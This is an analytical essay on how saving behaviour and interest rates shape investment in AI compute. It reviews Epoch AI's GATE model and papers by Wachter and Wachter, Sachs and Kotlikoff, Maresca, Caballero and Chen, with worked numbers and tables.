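Higher interest rates still reduce investment in buildings before investment in chips, but a data centre includes both. About a third of its cost goes on the building and the power supply, which makes the whole project nearly twice as sensitive to the required return as chips with a three-year life. A model that treats all compute investment as chips will therefore understate how much higher rates discourage it.

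All of this assumes that the productivity of compute stays constant. If AI is also becoming more useful, the extra revenue can easily outweigh a 25% or even a 39% rise in user cost, so data-centre construction can boom even while rates rise.

### Fixing the saving rate

*The AI Industrial Explosion* simplifies by assuming a constant saving rate in its main estimates of how saving affects growth, and its defence of this is reasonable. The standard alternative requires values for impatience and θ, and nobody knows whether either would stay the same in an economy that doubles every few years. An arms race could push saving very high, while attractive new consumer goods or fear that there might be no future could push it down. Trying several saving rates seems more honest than deriving one from a theory that may not apply.

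Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, a 2023 model of how quickly AI could automate the economy, also has no households that choose how much to save. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, output in each period feeds into the capital and compute available in the next, and investment in AI accelerates once people "wake up" to its economic potential. The investment rule matters a good deal in such a model. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* finds that if physical capital and technology stayed fixed, even unlimited AI thinking would raise GDP only about fourfold.

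When growth requires investment, a constant saving rate is a better approximation than it looks. In the AK economy, a household with θ = 2 saves 45% of net output if the return is 10%, 48% if it is 30% and 49% if it is 60%. Once the return is far above ρ, the saving rate stays close to 1/θ. A modeller could fix it there with little loss of accuracy, provided the economy has reached full automation. A modeller who instead fixes it at today's rate is implicitly guessing the value of θ.

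A fixed saving rate is a bad approximation for the years before AI arrives. In the twenty-year example, a household with a fixed saving rate would have kept investing 25 units after learning that it would become rich, whereas the household that looked ahead cut its investment to 11.

### Letting households look ahead

Epoch AI builds GATE on the *Ramsey–Cass–Koopmans* model, the standard model of a household that looks ahead. The household knows what is coming and chooses the consumption path it values most over its whole future. Expectations can therefore affect investment before anything has been automated.

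That effect may be smaller than in the model. If households are as slow to notice news as Crawley and Gamber found, they would start spending early only once AI growth was common knowledge.

It therefore helps to run a model with both an optimising household and a constant saving rate. If the two give similar paths for compute, the choice between them doesn't matter much. If the paths differ mainly before AI arrives, the result depends on whether ordinary people expect it.

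### Borrowing from the rest of the world

Fixing the interest rate means assuming that investors elsewhere will lend any amount at that rate. Economists call this an open economy with elastic capital. Wachter and Wachter make this assumption for the American AI sector and ask how much more productive AI capital must have become for the industry's spending to make sense.

The calculation starts from the $155 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested in 2022. If that spending only replaced capital that wore out, at 25% a year, the companies owned about $620 billion of capital. From 2024 to 2027 they will have spent about $2.45 trillion, including an estimated $1.09 trillion in 2027. Some of this replaces worn-out capital, and the rest is enough to raise their total to about $1.67 trillion, 2.7 times the starting amount. In this model, the capital a firm wants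 is proportional to its productivity, so AI must have become 2.7 times as productive, or at least managers must believe it has.

The required return does not affect this result if it stays constant, because it then changes the desired amount of capital by the same proportion before and after the boom. If it had risen from 15% to 18.5% in the meantime, productivity would need to have roughly tripled to justify the same spending. This correction is fairly modest because depreciation makes up most of the user cost.

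The assumption that the required return doesn't respond to how much firms borrow becomes harder to defend as spending grows. Wachter and Wachter suppose that in 2028 and 2029 there is a 50% chance each year that another boom of the same size will follow. The possibility alone raises the capital that firms want from $1.67 trillion to $2.97 trillion. If a boom then occurs in 2029, AI firms in the simplest version of the model invest $5.8 trillion that year, slightly more than the $5.7 trillion that the paper projects for all private fixed investment in the United States in 2027. Wachter and Wachter slow investment by assuming that firms close only a third of the gap between the capital they have and the capital they want each year. This adjustment represents delays in manufacturing and power supply, and the required return still doesn't change with borrowing.

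Their interest rate estimates come from a separate calculation. It has one representative household, with θ = 1 and a risk aversion of 3, and takes the household's consumption growth as given. Each year there is a 4% chance of a further AI boom. The risk-free rate rises from 3.6% to 4.2%, and the equity premium rises from 0.4% to 3.5%.

A half-point rise in the risk-free rate is surprisingly small, given that the paper's expected long-run growth is around 7% a year. The rise is small because this growth comes in rare jumps. Most years have no jump, and a cautious household saves in case the next one is a long time coming. With a risk aversion of 1 instead of 3, the risk-free rate rises by two points.

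The three-point rise in the equity premium assumes a distant future in which AI makes up the whole economy. If AI's share stays at the 39% it reaches in the paper's fastest scenario, the premium rises by only 0.6 points, although the risk-free rate still rises by about half a point. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, points out that the paper considers only AI's upside. A risk that AI goes badly could change both numbers.

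For someone modelling compute, the premium may matter more than the risk-free rate. Investors who finance a data centre take on the risk that AI disappoints, so their required return could rise by 3.5 points even though safe bonds yield only half a point more. A model that feeds only the risk-free rate into the user cost would miss most of the increase. (Treasury yields might not rise by even half a point. Wachter and Wachter estimate that faster growth would make American government debt safer, which could offset 20 to 40 basis points.)

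Wachter and Wachter don't feed these higher returns back into the firms' decisions, so we can't learn from their paper how far household saving would limit compute investment. An open economy is a sensible assumption for a small country, or for a large one whose AI boom the rest of the world doesn't share. The assumption fails if people everywhere expect AI to make them rich, because then foreigners want to save less too.

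### Savers who live on their wages

So far the household has owned the machines and could reinvest the income from them. In an *overlapping-generations* model, people save while they are young and working, and spend their savings when they are old. The young can save only out of their wages, which automation may reduce.

In *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012) build a simple model in which household saving limits investment. Young people do unskilled work and save half their earnings, which they invest in machines and their own training. When they are old, they live on the income from both. Machines can do the same work as the unskilled young. Then machines unexpectedly become ten times as productive.

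People who are old when the improvement occurs do extremely well because they own the machines. Output almost triples, from 18.1 to 51.9. But the wages of the young fall by half immediately and eventually by 60%, from 5.10 to 2.03, and their saving falls in the same proportion. The total amount of machines and skills drops from 2.55 to 1.01. Output settles at 22.7, about 25% higher than before the improvement, but every later generation is worse off than people were before it.

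The return on saving over a thirty-year generation roughly quadruples, equivalent to a rise in the annual interest rate from 5.6% to 10.6%. Capital in this model is scarce because the people who save have become poor, not because anyone is spending early in anticipation of riches. The higher return doesn't lead them to save more, since with θ = 1 they save half their wages whatever the return is.

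Machines replace labour in both the AK economy and Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, but the outcome depends on who receives the income from the machines and whether they have a reason to reinvest it. In the AK economy, a single household owns all the machines and reinvests a third or more of net output, and the economy takes off. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, the income goes to old people, who spend all of it before they die.

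A government could change who receives the income from machines. In one of Sachs and Kotlikoff's simulations, the state takes some of the machines from the old generation that got the windfall, keeps that stock intact, and gives the income from it to each new generation of young people. The young can then save more, and the economy ends up with 3.9 units of machines and skills instead of 1.0.

Benzell and colleagues develop the idea with workers who write software. In their model, a technological advance keeps old code useful for longer, so programmers compete with code that earlier programmers wrote. When the young save only 20% of their resources, national income first rises 16% and then falls to 13% below where it began. The economy has over 50% more code but 65% less capital, and the interest rate is higher. Capital falls because wages fall and because people use part of their savings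 to buy the rights to existing code. For AI, this suggests that households could put their savings into owning valuable software without funding any new data centres.

Higher saving improves the result a lot. If the young save 95%, national income ends up 18% higher, though capital still falls by 35% and the interest rate rises to 77% above its original level. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) uses a related model and also finds that better robots are more likely to hurt young and future workers when saving is low.

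These models should not be taken too literally. Each period lasts about thirty years, far too long for studying a race to build data centres. The models also assume that nobody leaves an inheritance and that no company keeps its profits to reinvest. Benzell and colleagues defend leaving out inheritances by citing studies in which families share surprisingly little across generations. Leaving out retained profits is harder to justify, since technology companies have used them to pay for much of their AI spending. If most saving comes from rich shareholders, a fall in wages may barely reduce it, which is why some models divide households by wealth instead of by age.

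### Holding the interest rate fixed to see what saving does

A modeller can measure the effect of household saving, whichever savers the model includes, by running the model once with an interest rate that adjusts and once with the rate held at its path in a world without AI. Everything else, including construction delays and risk premiums, stays the same. The effect is the difference in compute investment between the two runs.

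In the twenty-year example where AI income arrives by itself, the household invests 11 units if the interest rate can adjust and 25 if the rate is held at 3.5% a year, so the limit on saving removes more than half of the investment. If AI also quadruples what every project pays, the household invests 25 units when the rate can adjust. With the rate fixed at 3.5%, firms would want to invest 400 units, four times everything the household has.

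Checking what the fixed-rate run implies for consumption is therefore useful. If output minus investment is negative, the model requires foreign lenders, and the modeller should ask who they might be.

The test needs to change for an AK economy, because when machines earn 30% and the interest rate is fixed at 3%, investment has no limit and there is nothing useful to compare. A better benchmark is an economy that reinvests all of its net output and grows at 30% a year. Relative to that benchmark, a household with θ = 2 cuts growth by about half.

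If precautionary saving is strong enough to lower the interest rate, firms instead build more compute than in the fixed-rate run.

The comparison is worth repeating for θ = 1 and θ = 3. If the gap stays small, something else limits compute, such as chip production or the power supply, and a simpler model with a fixed interest rate is enough. If the gap is large and changes a lot with θ, a single forecast of compute investment depends mostly on a guess about how households save.

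## A full simulation: the GATE model

GATE models the whole world economy from 2025 onward, so there are no foreign lenders to make up a shortfall in saving. It solves for household saving and compute investment together.

### From investment to automation and back

Each year, the world in GATE divides its output among consumption, ordinary capital (such as houses and factories), AI hardware, research on better chips, and research on better AI software.

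The last three uses increase the computing power available for AI. Under Epoch AI's default settings, a dollar of hardware initially performs about 10^18 operations a year. Hardware research at first improves this by 27.5% a year, and software research makes each operation 70% more effective every year. Unlike hardware improvements, which only affect new chips, software improvements also make existing chips more productive. About 30% of the hardware stock wears out each year.

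GATE ranks all the tasks in the economy by how much training compute AI needs to learn them, and assumes that AI can already do 10% of them. Once the largest training run passes roughly 10^30.5 operations (adjusted for better software), each further tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points to that share. At 10^36.5, AI can do every task, including physical work. Letting an AI system run for longer on a hard task can make up for a training run that is up to about 300 times too small.

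In GATE, compute is used either to train AI or to run "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task is the compute used for it divided by the compute needed to match one person.

Digital and human workers then combine with ordinary capital to produce output. Tasks depend on one another, so those that still need people limit how much automating the others raises output. Suppose AI supplied unlimited labour for a third of all tasks while ordinary capital stayed the same. With the model's default settings, output would rise by half if nobody changed jobs, and would nearly double if the displaced workers all moved to the remaining tasks. Growth can therefore speed up long before AI can do every task.

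Some of the extra output pays for more chips and research, and the loop starts again. Once AI can do everything, the world can build workers as well as machines, and GATE comes to resemble the AK economy.

### What the planner maximises and what it knows

GATE's central planner chooses the path that gives a representative household the highest lifetime value, which is the sum over all years t of

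e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where c is consumption per person, β the discount rate and n population growth. (The paper writes θ as η and calls it risk aversion. The standard version of GATE has no uncertainty, so only the smoothing matters.)

The default θ is 1.45, and users can choose anything from 1 to 6. Epoch AI started from an average American elasticity of 0.594, or a θ of about 1.7, and lowered θ to the default because people in richer countries seem more willing to postpone consumption. The default is towards the low end of the estimates for people who own assets.

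The discount rate is 5%, with a range of 3% to 7%. It comes from the rates that governments use to weigh the future benefits of public projects. This source is questionable because those rates usually already account for people being richer later, and GATE accounts for this again through θ. The planner may therefore be too impatient and so invest too little.

The planner is otherwise well informed. It knows from the start that AI will be able to do every task, how much compute this will take, and how fast research will pay off. With an optional add-on, the planner starts out unsure how far automation can go and learns the answer as AI improves.

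GATE is too complicated to solve with algebra, so a computer starts with a guess at each year's decisions, calculates the household's lifetime value, and keeps adjusting the decisions in whatever direction raises it. This is gradient descent, the kind of search AI companies use to train their models. The search covers 160 years, with five decisions in each, but the results use only the first 80 so that the artificial end date doesn't distort them.

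### The interest rate that GATE leaves out

GATE's results include output, consumption, investment and automation, but no real interest rate. Epoch AI lists the absence of prices, wages and interest rates as a limitation, partly because market prices would provide an early check on the model.

Readers can still calculate an implied rate from the path of consumption, because the planner's choices obey the Euler equation. With the default settings, the real rate is roughly 5% plus 1.45 times the growth rate of consumption per person. Under the exact formula, consumption growth of 2% implies a real rate of 8%, 10% implies 21%, and 20% implies 37%.

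Even the first of these figures is far above real yields in November 2026, so the implied rates are more useful for comparing two GATE runs than for forecasting bond yields.

### How much the planner invests

The optimal plan invests far more in AI than the world has. *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch AI's June 2025 follow-up (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), reports that the planner would have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. That is more than 20 times what the five largest investors in AI data centres are on course to spend in 2027.

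By GATE's figures, the world normally saves about 27% of its output. Replacing ordinary capital as it wears out takes about the same share. If consumption stayed the same, AI investment of 24% of output would leave only 3% for houses, factories and roads, and the stock of ordinary capital would shrink by nearly 6% in the first year. Epoch AI confirms that the model's planner moves substantial resources from ordinary capital into chip factories and data centres. This is crowding out on a large scale, even though no interest rate appears in the results.

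Consumption catches up later, as output grows rapidly. Potlogea and Ho report growth of 23% a year by 2027 in the default run. Growth can exceed 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of them.

They also tried a much less favourable version, with three changes:

- Research pays off less for those who fund it than for society, so they do less of it.
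- Investors see a 50% chance that AI will never get past 30% of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over can't move to other tasks.

Growth in this version is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. The first two changes reduce AI investment in 2025 from 24% of output to about 15%. Almost all of this reduction comes from investors' doubts, since the lower payoff from research barely changes 2025 investment by itself.

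Potlogea and Ho consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and they treat the results as qualitative. The figure also depended on the world investing trillions in 2025, which it didn't do.

### Why smoothing doesn't hold the planner back

The planner takes consumption smoothing into account. If consumption per person is going to rise fivefold in ten years, an extra dollar will then be worth only a tenth as much as it is today. After discounting, a dollar invested now has to return $17 in ten years to be worthwhile, which is a return of 33% a year.

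The planner invests anyway because the returns in the model are even higher, at least at first. Households' future wealth in GATE depends on building chips and funding research, so consuming more now delays that wealth as well as the investment. Waiting for better chips doesn't help much either, because chips improve only through research spending.

In these conditions, a household with a low θ saves a lot. In an AK economy where machines earn 30%, the default household would save 57% of net output, so spending 24% of output on AI isn't surprising.

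Potlogea and Ho give a simpler reason. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI would capture much of this once it could do every job, so it makes sense to spend trillions to get there sooner. This explains well why a private investor might be interested, but it doesn't quite explain the planner's choice, because the representative household already receives those wages and gains nothing if they turn into profits. The household gains from the extra output of a workforce that can grow as fast as the supply of chips.

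Part of the early shift into AI also comes from Epoch AI's choice of starting point. By default, $450 trillion of ordinary capital produces $110 trillion of output. Ignoring adjustment costs, this capital earns only about 2% a year after depreciation. Because productivity outside AI never improves in GATE, a household with a 5% discount rate would let this capital run down even without AI. The planner therefore gives up unusually little by cutting back on buildings and factories.

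Real investors have further reasons for caution. Potlogea and Ho mention future regulation and taxes, the cost of robots, and conformism, and they admit that investors may see flaws in the model. They still regard the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is at least as good evidence that the model is missing something, since even the pessimistic version implies that the world should spend 15% of its output on AI.

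### Changing θ, the discount rate or adjustment costs

Epoch AI says that changing θ or the discount rate alters how aggressively the planner invests, but it gives no figures. In its experience, the settings that matter most are how much compute full automation takes, how early AI starts to automate more tasks on the way there, and the returns to research. Neither of the household's two parameters is among them. This is an informal judgement, and Epoch AI has planned a proper sensitivity analysis but not yet done it.

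The objective itself gives some idea of the effect. The table shows the return a ten-year investment must offer if consumption per person rises fivefold over those ten years.

| θ | Discount rate | Needed after ten years for each $1 | Return per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $8 | 23% |
| 1.45 | 3% | $14 | 30% |
| 1.45 (default) | 5% (default) | $17 | 33% |
| 1.45 | 7% | $21 | 35% |
| 3 | 5% | $206 | 70% |

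Moving the discount rate across its whole range changes the required return by only about five percentage points, while raising θ from 1.45 to 3 more than doubles the required return. In a full run, the planner would respond to a higher θ by choosing slower growth, so the required return would not rise this much. But GATE's results still might not hold under the higher estimates of θ for asset owners.

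GATE has a second brake on investment that is easy to confuse with consumption smoothing. Its *adjustment costs* make chips more expensive when the world buys them in a hurry, to represent the difficulty of expanding chip factories quickly. With the default settings, adding as many chips in one year as already exist costs ten times the normal price. Doubling ordinary capital in the same way costs only 1.5 times the normal price. (The documentation says that spending the full value of the ordinary capital stock in a year loses about 70% of the money, but its formula gives 27%. The corresponding loss for compute is 63%.)

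Nobody knows how steep these costs should be. Epoch AI's range puts the price of adding that many chips in a year at 2.3 to 156 times normal.

A higher θ and steeper adjustment costs both delay the arrival of chips, but in different ways. A higher θ makes the planner demand a higher return, so it consumes more in the early years and spends less on AI. Steeper adjustment costs reduce what each dollar buys, so spending can stay high while fewer chips arrive. They also give the planner a reason to start early and spread its purchases over more years. When spending is far above the value of the existing stock, ten times as much money buys only about 1.8 times as many chips. A good part of the $25 trillion is therefore the extra cost of buying chips quickly.

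A modeller can isolate the household's effect by changing θ while keeping adjustment costs fixed, and comparing the number of chips as well as the dollars spent. Epoch AI warns that the search for the best plan can fail if θ is very large or extremely close to 1, and suggests changing a setting slightly when a result looks odd, to see whether the answer jumps.

### What economists objected to

In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub recommended the paper for publication but questioned how well a planner represents the market. The two would lead to the same outcome if markets were complete and research benefited only those who paid for it. But AI companies neither receive all the benefits of their research nor bear all its risks, so they could invest too little or too much. Golub wanted to see how taxes, subsidies and races between companies would change the results. GATE's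 add-on for research covers only the case in which companies invest too little.

Golub's other main worry was that GATE treats how much people and AI depend on each other's work as fixed, although this is likely to change as AI improves. An AI system that now assists experienced staff might later supervise or replace them. The paper acknowledges this and leaves it for later versions. Golub also found the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial. Epoch AI bases the two-year timescale on data from 635 chip-factory projects, but has no comparable evidence for how steeply costs rise.

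The harshest criticism of how GATE models saving came from Benzell and Fradkin (2025), in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast on the Empiricrafting newsletter. Benzell, whose models of automation and saving appear in the previous section, thinks GATE probably understates how much people would cut their saving in anticipation of AI. GATE also ignores who receives the income. Workers now earn about two-thirds of it, but after full automation the owners of capital would earn all of it, so different people would be deciding how much to save.

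Benzell had told one of the model's creators a year earlier to let users set the saving rate. They could then adjust it to fit the theory they believed or to represent government deficits. This option would be a useful addition to the planner but not a replacement, because a fixed rate can't respond to expected wealth. Epoch AI's closest thing to a reply is its proposal for a version of the model with markets, which would produce wages and interest rates.

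Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and Epoch AI's researchers largely agree. The two groups disagree over whether milder settings fix the problem. When Benzell entered the most pessimistic values the simulator allowed, the simulated world economy still grew by 10% in 2030. Benzell argued that a useful model should at least be able to produce a future without a takeoff.

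Potlogea and Ho reply that adding more and more bottlenecks risks forcing a particular answer. That is a fair concern, but a simulator whose most pessimistic settings produce 10% growth already has a strong answer built in. Users can cap the share of tasks that AI will ever be able to do, but if the cap is high enough, the results before AI reaches it are usually similar to those without a cap.

Benzell and Fradkin also objected that GATE uses a single number for how easily any task can replace any other, from trimming hedges to driving buses. They suggested a value that makes tasks more dependent on one another, because the few that are hard to replace will hold the economy back. Potlogea and Ho tried much tighter bottlenecks and found that these typically did not prevent a large acceleration within five years.

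### Where the model stops working

Some of GATE's simplifications make growth too slow. For example, AI in the model improves only chips and AI itself, so it finds no new drugs and designs no better factories. Epoch AI left out other improvements partly because they could make growth accelerate without limit, which the search for an optimal plan can't handle.

Other simplifications make growth too fast. AI in the model needs no robots to do physical work and never runs short of training data. A single training run can also use any amount of compute, although Epoch AI cites research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 operations. With the default limits on software progress and running time, full automation would be barely possible at the top of that range and impossible at the bottom.

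Epoch AI acknowledges that the results are least reliable near and after full automation. Training is valuable in GATE mainly because it lets AI take over more human tasks. Once none are left, the planner stops training, although better AI might still do things that no human can. Benzell and Fradkin found that growth figures beyond this point were meaningless. The years before full automation are therefore better for studying saving, and they are also when the household's expectations matter most.

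Epoch AI doesn't present any of these results as its own forecast. As of December 2026, its documentation still lists θ as 1.45 and the discount rate as 5%, and the model still holds productivity outside AI constant.

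## Choosing whose saving sets the interest rate

A representative household earns the wages, owns the machines and buys the bonds. In a real economy, different people often do these things, and AI may make some of them rich while it puts others out of work. The prospect of AI can then raise or lower the safe interest rate, depending on who gains and which assets the others can buy with their savings.

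### When one household can stand for everyone

An economy has a group of workers and a group of owners, and each group consumes 50 units this year. Next year AI raises total output from 100 units to 110, and the owners get all of the extra 10. With θ = 1 and ρ = 1%, a representative household whose consumption grows by 10% needs a real rate of 11.1%. The workers expect no consumption growth, so they would accept 1%, while the owners expect 20% growth and would need 21.2%.

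If the two groups can lend to each other freely, unequal gains don't change the interest rate by themselves, so using a representative household gives the right rate. The owners borrow 2.3 units from the workers this year and repay 2.5 next year. Consumption then grows by 10% in both groups, and the rate is 11.1%.

Now suppose the owners can't borrow, because nobody will accept future AI profits as security. The workers would lend at any rate above 1%, but they find no borrowers, so the rate falls to 1%, where they stop trying to save, even though the economy is growing by 10%. When people can't borrow as much as they want, those keenest to save set the safe rate.

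In the Chicago Fed's model, adding households that couldn't borrow made little difference, because the remaining savers still expected to get richer. In this example, the savers are people who don't benefit from AI.

Bondholders and stockholders may also differ in how much they care about smoothing their consumption over time. Vissing-Jorgensen's estimates imply that if both groups expected 10% growth, American stockholders would need a real rate of 28% to 38%, while bondholders would need only 11% to 14%.

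### A race to own capital

When AI takes over a job, somebody still collects the income from the work. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that it goes to whoever owns capital when transformative AI arrives. (The model defines transformative AI by two changes that happen at once: productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year, and AI replaces all human labour.)

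The amount of AI labour is fixed, and equals the human labour it replaces. Each household's share of it is proportional to

(its capital / average capital)^λ

With λ = 0, everyone receives an AI worker that exactly replaces their own wage, so nobody has a reason to compete. With λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital permanently gets 10% more AI labour. Higher values bring the contest closer to winner-take-all.

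All households start with the same wealth and hold the same beliefs about when AI will arrive. Maresca takes these beliefs either from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecasts or from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose forecasts put more weight on the next few years. Households can buy capital or lend to one another through bonds, but only capital counts in the race.

These households discount the future by about 1% a year, so they value a permanent 1% rise in income almost 100 times as much as a 1% rise lasting one year. If there is a 2% chance that AI arrives next year, owning 1% more capital than everyone else is worth about 2% of a year's consumption. Buying that capital costs about 9.5% of a year's consumption, given the model's initial capital stock. The race to own more capital than others therefore adds about 20 percentage points to the return on the first year's saving, before households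 respond to it.

They respond by saving around 80% of output, compared with about 29% normally in the model's economy. The table shows the interest rates in the first year.

| Beliefs about arrival | λ | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 0 (no race) | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Cotra | 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% |
| Metaculus | 0 (no race) | 3.07% | 5.66% |
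| Metaculus | 1 | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| Metaculus | 4 | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Most of λ's effect on the one-year rate comes from having a race at all. Under the Metaculus beliefs, raising λ from 0 to 1 adds 13 points, and raising it from 1 to 4 adds only about two more. With these beliefs, the rate also spikes in the first five years and then declines if AI has still not arrived, whereas with Cotra's it climbs more gradually.

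No household gets ahead, because they all save equally hard. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because they would all be better off if they could agree to save less.

### How saving and interest rates rise together

More saving usually lowers interest rates by making capital plentiful. In Maresca's model, it lowers the return on productive capital, but the bond rate still rises because a bond gives its owner no claim on AI labour.

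Suppose a machine earns 2% a year, and owning it for the year is worth another 8% because of the AI labour it might bring. A bond has to pay 10% to be as attractive. If it paid less, every household would try to borrow to buy machines. Since all households are the same, none of them lends or borrows, and the bond rate is the rate at which none of them wants to.

The Euler equation holds throughout. Households in the race cut consumption very sharply at first, so it has a long way to rise afterwards. With θ = 1, a one-year rate of 16.34% corresponds to consumption growth of about 15% over the year. Without the race, households consume more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years and run down its capital, as we would expect from consumption smoothing.

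The right return to use in the user cost of a data centre is the low one that owners of capital accept, not the 16% bond rate. Using the bond rate would suggest that the race discourages building, but in the model the race encourages it, because households are willing to own machines that earn very little. A company in this economy would want to sell shares rather than issue bonds.

### How far the race depends on its assumptions

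The bond rate rises only if lending to others does not count towards a household's share of AI labour. If lending counted just as owning machines does, a bond would have to pay only what a machine earns. That return falls as households save more, so the same competition for AI labour would lower the interest rate.

There is a reasonable case for leaving bonds out, because a shareholder in a company that replaces its staff with AI automatically gets the extra profit, while a lender gets only the agreed interest. But Maresca also allows for AI labour to be divided up through politics, and in that case a billionaire who holds Treasuries might do as well as one who holds shares.

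The formula also treats all capital alike, so a block of flats gets its owner as much AI labour as a data centre of the same value. The model therefore predicts that total investment would boom, but not that the money would go into compute.

Assuming a fixed amount of AI labour is a more serious limitation. If households could build more of it, their saving would no longer be collectively pointless, because it would pay for something useful and might bring transformative AI forward. Maresca acknowledges that the pace of AI probably depends on investment, but defends the simplification as a way to isolate the effect of people's beliefs. The paper's suggested extensions include letting households accumulate AI labour as they do machines.

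Maresca concedes that saving 80% of output is extreme, and expects that limits on borrowing, differing beliefs and gradual automation would lower that figure without changing the direction of the result. Differing beliefs could shrink the effect a great deal. If only a tenth of households expected transformative AI, they could borrow from the other nine-tenths, who would have no reason to refuse a slightly better rate than usual. The paper notes that most households probably don't expect transformative AI.

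### Owners who save more as they get richer

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, divides the economy into workers, who own nothing and spend their whole wage, and capitalists, who own everything. The capitalists value wealth for its own sake as well as for the consumption it buys. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them while extra wealth keeps its appeal, so they become willing to hold capital at a lower return. Once wealth and consumption have settled down, the real interest rate is

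r = ρ / (1 + ωW)

where W is the capitalists' wealth and ω is how strongly they want wealth for its own sake. (The paper writes ω as θ. Its smoothing parameter, in the sense used so far, is 1.)

When AI does workers' tasks, income shifts from wages to profits, which makes the capitalists richer. AI labour also keeps ordinary machines in use, so each new unit of capital earns as much as the last until data, power or companies' ability to absorb AI runs short. Until then, the return that capitalists require falls as they get richer, while the return on capital stays flat.

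As a result, the economy can settle at either of two levels of capital. In Caballero's numerical example, which illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate, the upper level is a third higher than the lower one, and the formula gives a real rate of 2.6% at the upper level and 3.0% at the lower. Without the taste for wealth (ω = 0), the required return would be 7% however rich the capitalists were, and there would almost always be only one level.

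An economy at the lower level can't reach the upper one if investors value capital correctly, because capital first has to grow by 11% to pass a threshold, and correct prices don't justify that much investment. Investors have to overestimate the return on AI for a while. In the example, the smallest constant overestimate that works is about 0.3 percentage points a year, but investors learn from disappointing results, so their initial overestimate has to be larger. If they start with an overestimate of five points, the economy passes the threshold when the error takes 20 years to halve, but when it halves in one year, share prices crash too early and capital gradually returns to its starting level.

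In Caballero's July 2026 version, the interest rate rises during the boom because firms want to invest more and capitalists have to postpone consumption to pay for it. The rate falls below its starting point only later, once the capital is in place and the capitalists are richer. The May version gave saving a larger role in the boom itself, because the shift of wealth to capitalists lowered the required return and so helped to justify high share prices.

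In the paper's accounting, rising share prices provide no resources for investment. If a capitalist's shares go up by $1 million, their wealth and measured income both rise by $1 million, but the economy has no more goods than before. Investment has to come out of profits that capitalists don't consume. Counting these gains as saving would therefore exaggerate how much an AI boom can finance itself.

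The fall in the interest rate is also small, from 3.0% to 2.6%. The example has no long-run growth, so consumption smoothing stops mattering once the economy settles down. If AI raised long-run growth, each extra percentage point of growth would add a point to the rate, so less than half a point would cancel the decline. AI also adds only about 7% to the effective workforce in the example. The example gives a good reason to expect lower rates after a successful investment boom, but not after growth of 10% or 30% a year.

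### Workers who can buy only safe assets

In Caballero's model, the wage never falls below its starting level, so workers have little reason to fear losing income. A second paper, by Maresca, which Marginal Revolution reported, reaches the opposite conclusion from Caballero's, partly because workers who expect to lose most of their income have a strong reason to save.

In Maresca's model, some people depend on their wages and can buy only safe assets. *AI could send interest rates higher*, an article in the financial newsletter The Breakdown, quotes Maresca's explanation that these people save more in a desperate attempt to protect their purchasing power. Their saving pushes the safe rate down to about zero, even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. The equity premium rises from 6% to more than 20%.

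A small risk of losing one's income is enough to do this. A worker with θ = 2 and ρ = 1% whose consumption normally grows by 2% a year is content with a real rate of 5.1%. If there is also a 1.6% chance each year that AI will cut the worker's consumption by half, that rate falls to zero. For an owner whose consumption would double in the same event, the rate is 6.3%.

Owners would like to borrow from workers at 0%. If they could do so without limit, they would bid the rate back up, as in the economy of workers and owners at the start. The rate stays near zero only if owners are unable or unwilling to borrow that much. One reason might be that if few people can buy shares, those few carry all of the risk that AI disappoints, and borrowing to buy more shares would add to it. They then want a much higher return, which fits with an equity premium above 20%.

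This premium raises the cost of compute. If the safe rate starts at 2%, shareholders require a return of 8% before and at least 20% afterwards. For a data centre that loses 15% of its value each year, the annual user cost then rises from 23% of its price to at least 35%, an increase of about half. Investment would not necessarily fall, because faster growth would also bring in more revenue. But a near-zero Treasury yield would not mean that AI companies could raise money cheaply.

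How much workers save also depends on when they expect to lose income. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, automation reduces workers' saving because their wages have already fallen. Workers who still have a job but expect to lose it can save more. The same people could therefore hold interest rates down by saving before AI arrives, but be unable to save much afterwards.

### Shares as insurance against AI

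Worried people who can buy shares may choose AI companies in particular. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models investors who can buy listed AI shares but not the private stakes of founders and early investors. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write all of the paper except a preface and most of one appendix.

In the main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the investors' share of it, so their own consumption falls by 25%. Dividends on AI shares more than triple, while those on other shares rise by a fifth. Because AI shares pay off when investors need the money, investors bid up their price in advance. If the leap has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times. If the chance is 0.1%, the two ratios are nearly the same, at 10.4 and 9.8.

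The risk of extinction weakens the effect, because insurance is worthless if nobody survives to collect it. If a fifth of such leaps killed everyone, AI shares would sell for only 20.5 times their dividends.

Chen gives no safe interest rate, but we can work one out from the investors' Euler equation. Without extinction risk, raising the yearly chance of a leap from zero to 1% lowers the safe rate from 12.8% to 10.4%. Both figures are far above actual yields, mainly because the example uses a θ of 4, so only the direction and rough size of the change matter.

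As evidence, Chen notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. This is weak support, as Chen admits, because technology companies' faster profit growth could explain much of the difference.

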